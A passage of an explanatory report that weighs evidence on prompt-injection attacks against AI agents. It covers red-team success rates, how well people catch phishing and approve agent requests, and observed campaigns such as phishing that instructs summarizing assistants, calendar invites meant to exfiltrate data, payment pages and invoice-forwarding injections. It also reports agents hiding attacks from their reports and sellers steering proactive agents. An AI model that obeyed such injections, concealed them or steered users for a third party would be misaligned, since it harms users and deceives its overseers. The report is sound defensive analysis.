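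Progress has been uneven within the same generation of models, however. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct injections, in which the user is the attacker, but 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads strangers' email. If the indirect test is the same as Astra's, attacks succeed against Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks for the previous generation.

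### Why published rates differ

The number of attempts can change an attack's success rate more than the choice of model does. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's card both have a rate of 8.5%, but Gemini's is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while Astra's is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds. If Gemini's attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 15 would succeed about 74% of the time.

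That calculation probably exaggerates the success rate over many attempts, because attempts aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 17.8% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%, presumably because the attack never worked in some scenarios, however often the attacker tried. A test therefore has to measure both rates, since the rate for many attempts can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one.

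Fixed attacks also become easier to resist over time. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. A high score on such a test may show only that the model has learned to resist old attacks, as the email study found for existing types of injection. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. For the same reason, Gray Swan plans to hold new rounds every quarter with new scenarios and models.

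Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them internally. Astra's rate of 0.21% may therefore partly reflect training against the same attacker, and the Gray Swan result, based on attacks written by outsiders, is probably more informative. Changes in the attacker can also make a newer model look worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% for coding in February, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 2.09% in June. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or the test may have been harder.

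These percentages cover only hostile messages written for the test, not all incoming email, and most people receive few or no hostile messages of this kind. Estimating the risk to a particular user would also require knowing how many injections reach their inbox and whether real attackers write them as well as the testers do.

Finally, the success rate also depends on the product built around the model. In computer use, safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed from 78.6% to 57.1%. OpenAI's Dots, which launched on GPT-6 Astra, also have protections that could stop an attack that would succeed against the model alone. But a Dot reads incoming material every day, which gives an attacker many more chances than a test of 15 attempts. Astra's 8.5% could therefore be too high or too low for a Dot.

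## What do humans still catch when an agent acts for them?

Attack success rates in tests measure how a model performs, sometimes with automatic safeguards, but they don't account for the people who might still stop an attack. A person can do this by not opening the message, by refusing the action it leads to, or by noticing the harm afterwards. As an agent gains autonomy, these three checkpoints disappear, usually in that order.

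*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives an everyday example of the later steps. A language-learning app sends a notification about a new unit, and the agent offers to book 15 minutes the next evening for reviewing café phrases. It changes nothing until the user agrees. Two days later it books a session on asking for directions without checking first and then reports what it has added, so the user can object only after the booking is made.

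| What the agent does | Opening | Approving | Noticing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a person reads and acts | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Summarizes a batch of mail on request | Mostly gone, since the user picks the batch and not the items | Remains | Remains |
| Reads unprompted, asks before acting | Gone | Remains, but the user may see only the request | Remains |
| Acts first, reports afterwards | Gone | Gone | Remains, if the report is complete |
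| Acts without reporting | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless the harm shows up elsewhere |

The last row also includes agents that leave the attack out of their reports. Most of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition had to cause this omission.

### The chance of harm as a product

For a single hostile message, the chance of harm is the product of four probabilities:

*chance of harm = item read × instruction followed × action approved × harm unnoticed*

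Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. "Approved" is 100% if the action needs no approval, and "unnoticed" means that nobody notices in time to prevent or undo the damage.

In an invented example, a person opens 30% of hostile messages and obeys 5% of those she opens, and a colleague who must sign off stops her half the time. The agents read everything and need no approval.

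| | Read | Followed | Approved | Unnoticed | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a colleague | 30% | 5% | 50% | 100% | 0.75% |
| Agent that resists well | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Agent that resists less well | 100% | 8.5% | 100% | 100% | 8.5% |

The first agent is slightly safer than the person, even without any human checkpoints. The second is about 11 times as dangerous. Removing people therefore raises the risk only when the agent follows a larger share of hostile messages than would get past the human checks, which is 0.75% in this example.

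The comparison assumes that the agent replaces the person. Someone who connects an agent to her mailbox but still reads her own mail is exposed to both risks, from different messages. A fake invoice may fool her but not the agent, and she may not see or understand a prompt injection aimed at the agent.

The factors also can't simply be copied from separate studies. An attack that gets past a well-trained model is probably subtler than average, so the request it leads to may also be harder for a person to recognize. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% rate in the competition already includes part of the "unnoticed" factor because of the concealment requirement.

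### How often people fall for phishing

Phishing emails impersonate someone the recipient trusts, typically to get a password. Many employers send simulated ones to their own staff, and the logs from these tests are the best available evidence of how well people catch deceptive messages.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients opened 35% of the emails, clicked the link in 12.5%, reported 5.6% as suspicious and gave away their login details in 3.0%. These figures suggest that about one in twelve people who opened a message gave away their login details, but this estimate is rough because the figures for opening and login details come from only some of the 17 campaigns.

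That is somewhat worse than the hypothetical person, who obeyed 5% of messages. With these figures and no colleague to intervene, an agent acting without approval would be safer if it followed fewer than 3% of hostile messages. For a one-click exploit, where the click alone does the damage, the threshold rises to about 12%.

How often people click on a phishing email depends heavily on its wording. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Only 1.8% clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had done so at least once, so an attacker who keeps sending emails can eventually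 get a click from most of a workforce.

These rates apply only to messages that reach the inbox. The hospital had set its mail system to let the simulated emails through, but a filter would stop some real ones before a person or an agent could read them.

Training does little to help people resist phishing. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and the trained groups' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower. Employees saw the training page only after clicking a bad link, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology company. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of a much smaller untrained group, a difference that chance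 could easily explain.

In an earlier 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training people after they clicked could even make them more susceptible. By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees who fell for simulated phishing dropped from 8.5% to about 4.2% over a year of continuous exercises. But Ho and colleagues warn that a decline over time can simply mean that later emails were less convincing, so they kept an untrained group throughout their study.

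The human baseline is therefore fairly fixed, while newer agents have become better at resisting injections.

### What colleagues notice

Employees also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. At the financial company, 9.6% of recipients reported the simulated email, and half of the reports came within 21 minutes. Rozema and Davis found that for nine of the 17 emails that were both clicked and reported, the first report came before the first click. It typically came about half an hour earlier, and they think a security team would need automatic tools to act in that time. Lain and colleagues also found that staff reports detected new campaigns quickly, and that employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months.

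The formula covers only one message to one reader, so it leaves out how a few suspicious people can protect hundreds of colleagues by reporting a message before the others open it. If agents process the mail on arrival, the half hour disappears, and employees who never look at a message can't report it. An agent could report the attack instead, but only if it recognizes it.

People also seem to be poor at noticing when someone has compromised their agent and is using it to deceive them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed this kind of deception.

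### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most published data on approval come from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

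A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people will push back when a question is worth answering.

Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

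Approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve, would explain the decline. It may not be the only cause, because testers who click quickly probably also get through more requests. None of the testers' own files were at risk in the test environment, so people protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, because it published the result in support of an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a careful user could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

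Hossain and colleagues tested whether people do better with more information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hostile instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the full invoice data into the report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in this request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

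Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around a statement of what the action would do, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice data.

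| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Participants took about twice as long with either of the fuller screens as with the short description, and found the fuller screens considerably more demanding.

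These volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two groups saw different requests, but the circumstances probably explain more of the gap. Reviewing was the volunteers' only job, it lasted 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe. A real user is trying to get something else done and may see hundreds of safe requests before an unsafe one.

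As a rough illustration, suppose an agent follows 8.5% of hostile messages and then has to ask for approval. If people approve unsafe requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of harm falls only to 7.3%. At the volunteers' approval rates, it would fall to 4.7% with the short description and 2.1% with the statement of consequences. A well-designed request could remove about three-quarters of the risk, while a badly designed one could remove hardly any.

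### Fewer requests, or none

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a human for approval more often can make an agent less safe. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while a reviewer who gets hundreds is approving everything by the three-hundredth, including the malicious one. If attention is limited, each routine request uses up some of the attention that important requests need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer is also the user, who has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps and anticipating the possible consequences of each.

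Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn them off, which removes the checkpoint. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen to the files (some reports involved both). In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant requests is often an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over.

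Attackers may come to exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since a tired user may keep saying yes only to stop the questions.

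None of this is a good reason to remove human approval entirely. In an early evaluation, Anthropic's automatic check let through 17% of 52 real Claude Code actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. Anthropic called switching to the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

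Rules written in advance may not be a good substitute for approving each action. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. But participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

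Anthropic's experiment suggests how much human review adds to an automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check had blocked. The commands the check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two average miss rates would slightly overstate the safety of the combination. Having a tired person review everything after such a check would achieve very little. A rested person who sees only a few irreversible actions, with the evidence next to them, might catch considerably more, though neither study tested this.

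Experienced users seem to be moving towards fewer approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for a programmer watching the screen, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent that reads email overnight.

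### When the user keeps the final say

Approval also assumes that the agent presents the choice fairly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, using proactive agents, which offer suggestions without being asked. It reported that a company could get such an agent to promote its product just by adding instructions to the material about that product. The company couldn't see the user's private information, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions, and the user still made the final decision.

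An agent running GPT-5 chose among three options for each user in tasks such as shopping and travel, and could propose one. Wang and colleagues ran the same 144 cases with and without the hostile instructions, in three existing test environments for proactive agents. Six language models played the users. The table shows how often, on average, these simulated users chose the company's target.

| Environment | Without instructions | With instructions | Gain in percentage points |
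|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The target always met the user's core requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse than its rivals in quality and cost. Simulated users chose it less often in those cases, but they still sometimes chose it. The study therefore shows that simulated users can be steered between plausible options, but not that they can be persuaded to accept something useless.

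Part of the gain came from the agent proposing the target more often. In PARE, the rate at which it did so rose from 43% to almost 100%, and the users accepted 87% of the proposals, up from 22%. In ProPerSim, acceptance rose only from 73% to about 80%, so most of the effect came from the change in what the agent proposed.

The proposals were persuasive because the agent used what it knew about the user. The company gave it no personal details and instructed it only to connect the product to whatever it knew about the user's needs. Wang and colleagues then showed simulated users 43 pairs of proposals from PARE again. The users accepted 91% of the proposals with the personal connection and 56% of the proposals without it. Making the impersonal proposals longer raised acceptance only to 60%, and the users rejected every proposal that matched the product to the wrong needs.

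A user who checked the agent's reasons for recommending the product would mostly have found them accurate, so the seller's influence is harder to catch than a request to send a file to a stranger. The statement of consequences that helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would be less useful here, because the request is openly to buy the product. The user lacks a fair account of the alternatives and doesn't know that a seller influenced the advice.

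Models played all the users, so the gains don't show how people would behave. Real users might be more sceptical, particularly after a bad experience. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* found that a single misjudged intervention sharply reduced human participants' trust in the agent. This loss of trust protects users only if they realize that the advice was bad.

Wang and colleagues also tried 25 longer conversations about commitments such as unpaid responsibilities, in which the simulated user could raise objections. With GPT-5 playing both sides, the user fully agreed to the company's goal in two conversations (8%) without the instructions and in six (24%) with them.

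## What have attackers and websites been seen doing?

Evidence on how many hostile messages exist and who writes them comes mainly from one large search of the public web and from security companies that inspect their customers' email and web traffic. Tests show only what an agent might do with such a message.

This evidence can show four different things: that someone attempted an attack, that an agent in ordinary use read the attacker's instructions, that the agent followed them, and that someone lost money or data as a result. Attempts are by far the easiest to observe. Anyone can find a hostile web page with a good enough search, but normally only an agent's user or maker can tell whether the agent followed the instructions on it.

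### Instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions meant for AI systems, using 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After removing these, the team had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They found more examples through Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

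Only the Common Crawl part shows how common these injections are, because the team collected only matches from the other two sources. About one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that opened 100 of these pages a day at random would encounter one about every three and a half years. Real agents don't browse at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but even among fairly popular sites, job boards and shopping sites had more than their share, and people send agents to both.

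Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people publish on a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. The operators' injections came from only 179 hosts (a host is roughly one website), so their share depends heavily on how many pages a few operators have. In the full collection, 1,463 injections on just two hosts are requests for a story on some subject.

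The aims vary widely. Some injections have more than one, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict reuse of personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
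| Promote a product, source, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain confidential information | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive. This distinction is hard to make because much of the disruption is aimed at scrapers, programs that copy websites' content in bulk, and a site owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper may well consider this defence. Motives are also mixed in hiring. Forty-eight injections promote a job candidate to an AI system that screens applications, while some employers put instructions in their application forms to expose candidates who let an agent apply for them.

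Almost none of the injections were aimed at the kind of theft that EchoLeak made possible. Thirteen were attempts to obtain confidential information, of which nine were for the developer's standing instructions and only four were for other secrets. Another 157 were meant to make an AI system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases if an agent had the tools and permission to run them.

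These numbers are a lower bound, and the true number of theft attempts is probably much higher. A keyword search misses unusual wording, languages other than English and text inside images. Thieves have good reason to avoid the phrases that filters look for, unlike site owners who only want to deter scrapers. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login, and it would miss hostile text that a site shows only to agents. The study did not cover email.

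About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. The practice may be growing, as Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025. About 87% of the injections are invisible to human visitors.

### Whether models obey the web's instructions

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different injections from their collection on 13 models. They gave each model the page containing the injection in four forms and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%).

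| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Keeping the page's structure seems to help because it gives the model clues that an instruction isn't part of what a visitor would read. But part of the apparent benefit is an artefact, because HTML and full responses were often too long for the model, and it couldn't follow the instruction in trials that failed. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because few of its trials failed, and its rate was still lower, at 1.1% compared with 3.9% for plain text.

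Closed commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, obeyed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 trials. They pointed out the injection in a quarter of their answers, while small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

These rates are lower than the ones skilled attackers achieved against email agents. Most injections on the web are fixed text not written for a particular model, and many use techniques years behind those seen in a competition. The models in the test also had no tools, so a model that obeyed an injection only produced a strange summary. Khodayari and colleagues did not measure whether an agent with tools would have done something harmful.

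### Email written for spam filters

When criminals first commonly used email text written for AI readers, they were apparently targeting security software. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, wrote in May 2026 that most of the cases they saw were phishing emails with extra text meant to make an AI-based filter judge the message harmless. They described attacks on agents that manage a mailbox as "mostly proof of concept" and did not expect to see many until such agents were the norm. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had found a few dozen different cases of the filter trick in one week but "did not see it work."

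Sublime Security calls this prompt injection, but its published examples contain no instructions. They are closer to the old spam technique of padding a message with innocent words. The company's terms also differ from most researchers'. On its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, "indirect" injection means misleading a filter, and "direct" injection includes an email that makes an agent forward or delete mail. Different vendors' counts of "indirect prompt injection" may therefore measure different things.

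### Payment pages for agents

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two campaigns. One used sites that looked like programming documentation. An agent looking there for help with an error would read that it had to buy a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the operator could make money from them too. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same operator, each linked to a similar site. According to SC Media, the other sites also asked for small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

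Zscaler built an agent, gave it a way to pay and no spending limit, and sent it to one of the sites in a closed test without real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model against which attacks had also succeeded most often in Gray Swan's competition. Requiring the agent to ask before each purchase would have let its user refuse, though a busy programmer might approve $3 for a software licence.

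The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site. None of the 26 models identified the fake as official when they could also read the real site. GPT-5.4 did so when it had other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it had no other sources. Zscaler describes its results for both campaigns as "measurable real-world impact", but all of these results come from its own tests.

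The cryptocurrency wallet named on the payment site had received money, which is the closest thing to evidence of a loss. But the payments were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler doesn't identify any agent that paid.

Other accounts made stronger claims than Zscaler. The security company Rescana wrote of "confirmed cryptocurrency payments". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the entry as its official view, but someone counting incidents from the database could easily count this one as a theft.

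### Tools for sale

At the end of July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint, an email security company, had samples of the tools' output, which shows at least that the tools exist.

The calendar tool is the most directly suited to unprompted reading. Criminals have long sent invitations with malicious links, but someone had to click them. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an agent that summarizes the day's events may then read it. The sample Proofpoint examined was meant to make an agent upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction.

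An advertisement for a tool is weaker evidence than an attempted attack, because it doesn't show that anyone bought or used the tool. Proofpoint had not seen the email technique used regularly or on a large scale, and thought it debatable whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as intended. It says the technique has been slow to catch on because attacks on people still work very well, so criminals have little reason to change. It mentions one concrete earlier case, a scam page found by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 that contained instructions meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

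*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that most reporting on such attacks still came from research and speculation. Some coverage was less cautious, such as an August article in Cybersecurity Dive that said the AI "executes the commands", as though this had been observed. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) more carefully noted that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation and that an agent can encounter malicious content without the attack succeeding.

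### Email for a person and an assistant

By October, security companies were reporting real emails that contained instructions for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a campaign that Barracuda, another email security company, described on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence, but its attachment would steal a password or install malware. It also contained instructions for any AI assistant summarizing the inbox to present the message as legitimate or urgent. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation.

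This attack requires far fewer permissions than most of those in earlier sections. Limiting an assistant to reading would not prevent it, because the recipient takes the harmful step and the assistant doesn't need to send, buy or open anything. Someone who might have ignored the email hears about it from software she trusts, so she is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

Barracuda's other examples included an invoice email that would add a false task to the assistant's summary, asking the employee to change a supplier's payment details, and a résumé containing instructions for screening software to give the applicant full marks. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant produced the false summary.

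### An invoice with instructions for an agent

On 22 October, Sublime Security observed invoice fraud emails that carried instructions for email agents (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The emails went mostly to financial controllers, the people who oversee a company's accounts. They appeared to come from the recipient's own chief executive or a co-founder, and contained invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. A fake earlier conversation made the request look routine, and an expiring 10% discount gave the controller a reason to hurry.

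The text for agents contained only an instruction to forward the email and its invoice to an address that seemed to belong to the target's own accounts department. An agent that obeyed would have sent the invoice in the financial controller's name to the people who pay invoices, as if the controller had endorsed it. No data would have gone to the attacker and the message would have stayed within the company, so a rule that blocks an agent from writing to outsiders might not catch this.

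Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the text for agents, some included it in their summary, and some recognized the injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent doesn't list any model that forwarded the email, and it isn't clear whether the models could forward email in the test. Trent suggests how an agent could have helped the fraud, but doesn't report that Sublime observed this.

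The fraud did not depend on an agent, and the same scheme still runs on a large scale against people alone. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of each target company and asked its accounts department for nearly $50,000. Adding a few lines for an agent to such a campaign would take hardly any work, although nobody has yet published evidence on whether doing so is profitable.

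### What the cases establish

The table separates what each report shows from what its authors or later writers inferred.

| Case | Attempt seen | Agent in ordinary use read it | Agent obeyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web measurement (Khodayari and colleagues) | Yes, 15,387 injections | Not shown | Only in tests, 81 of 5,200 trials | Not shown |
| Payment sites (Zscaler) | Yes | Not shown | Only in tests, 4 of 26 models | Not shown; wallet payments don't match |
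| Fake DeBank site (Zscaler) | Yes | Not shown | Only in tests, 2 of 26 models | Not shown |
| Criminal tools (Proofpoint) | Advertisements and samples | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Phishing for people and assistants (Barracuda, via Mascellino) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Invoice fraud (Sublime, via Trent) | Yes | Not shown | Not reported, even in tests | Not shown |

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost something because an agent obeyed a criminal's instructions. They don't even document an agent in ordinary use reading one of the messages, though some surely did. The web injections have been public for a year or more, and millions of people now use agents that browse.

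The companies that published the cases benefit when readers are alarmed. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) was already promoting the company's email protection as a defence against prompt injection in July 2025. Sublime's product page lists an announcement about protecting email agents from injection dated 21 October 2026, one day before the company observed the invoice campaign. These interests are a reason to ask how many messages the companies saw, which neither Mascellino's nor Trent's account gives. They are no reason to think that either company invented anything, and firms that scan large amounts of email are the most likely to notice a new kind of attack.

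The same companies are more believable when they play the danger down, because they gain nothing by it. Sublime's remarks in May about mailbox agents and Proofpoint's in July about the slow start are therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks were uncommon in the first half of 2026. They are weaker evidence about the period since September, when Dots and Muse brought background reading of email to a mass market.

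Losses would also be hard to see. A programmer whose agent spent $3 on a useless licence may never look at the charge. A company that paid one of the $88,000 invoices would almost certainly notice eventually, but it would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud unless somebody checked whether the financial controller or an agent had forwarded the email.

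## How do an attacker's costs and returns change when the target is an agent?

No published case yet shows a criminal making money because somebody's agent obeyed hostile instructions. One possible reason is that such attacks don't pay. An attacker who wants money has to earn more from the attempts that work than all the attempts cost together, and a simple formula shows what this depends on:

*expected profit = targets × success rate × value per success − fixed cost − targets × cost per attempt*

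The targets are the agents that process the message. An attacker who writes to a million addresses may reach far fewer agents, because many inboxes don't have one. The success rate is the share of those agents from which the attacker gets what they wanted. The product's filters, the model's training and any person who has to approve the action can all lower this rate, so it should usually be lower than when the same attack is tested on the model alone.

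The value of a success is what the attacker can keep, which may be much less than the victim loses. The fixed cost is what the attacker spends once, such as the price of an exploit or the weeks spent learning to get past a product's filters. The cost per attempt is the money and work the attacker must repeat for each target, from sending an email to reading up on the recipient.

### Two invented campaigns

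The inputs in both examples are invented, although $5 million is within the range that brokers have offered for a zero-click phone exploit.

Suppose a buyer pays $5 million for a phone exploit and uses it on 50 people. If every attempt works and costs nothing extra, the buyer needs $100,000 of value from each person to break even. If ten attempts fail, the buyer needs $125,000 from each of the other 40. Using the exploit on 500 people would lower the break-even value to $10,000 per person, but each use also increases the chance that somebody notices the attack and the phone's maker fixes the flaw. Few people have $100,000 that a thief could take through their phone, but an intelligence service may be willing to pay that much for a minister's messages.

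Suppose a criminal spends $2,000 in total on a message that 100,000 agents read. At a success rate of 0.05%, the message works on 50 of them. If each success is worth $40, the campaign brings in $2,000 and breaks even.

| Success rate | Successes | Income at $40 each | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | $200 | −$1,800 |
| 0.05% | 50 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0.5% | 500 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
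| 5% | 5,000 | $200,000 | $198,000 |

The costs are the same in every row, so the success rate determines whether the campaign loses money or is very profitable. If an agent's maker cuts the rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, the attacker makes no profit, even though the message still works on 50 people. The phone exploit's profit is much less sensitive to changes in the success rate, because that rate is already close to the maximum.

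The cost per attempt matters just as much. If the criminal also spent five minutes researching each recipient, at $12 an hour, that would add $1 per target, or $100,000 in all. The message would then have to work on more than 2.5% of agents to break even. Rearranging the formula gives the general rule:

*break-even success rate = (fixed cost ÷ targets + cost per attempt) ÷ value per success*

When an attacker reaches more agents, the fixed cost is divided among more attempts, but the cost of each attempt stays the same. A very large campaign can therefore recover the cost of expensive preparation, but it can't recover the cost of even a few minutes of work on each victim unless the victims are worth a lot.

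### Trying the same agent again

An attacker who wants one particular person's data can't make up for failures by succeeding against other victims, but can try the same person again. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200).

Treating attempts as independent is unrealistic, because it assumes that the result of one tells the attacker nothing about the next. If one message in a hundred works half the time on a given agent and the other 99 never work, a message picked at random has a 0.5% chance of success. An attacker who sends 200 messages, each picked separately at random, has a 63% chance that at least one works, but one who picks a single message and sends it 200 times has only about a 1% chance, because 99 of the 100 messages never work. Attackers therefore gain more from trying different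 ideas than from sending more emails, and coming up with good ideas takes skill.

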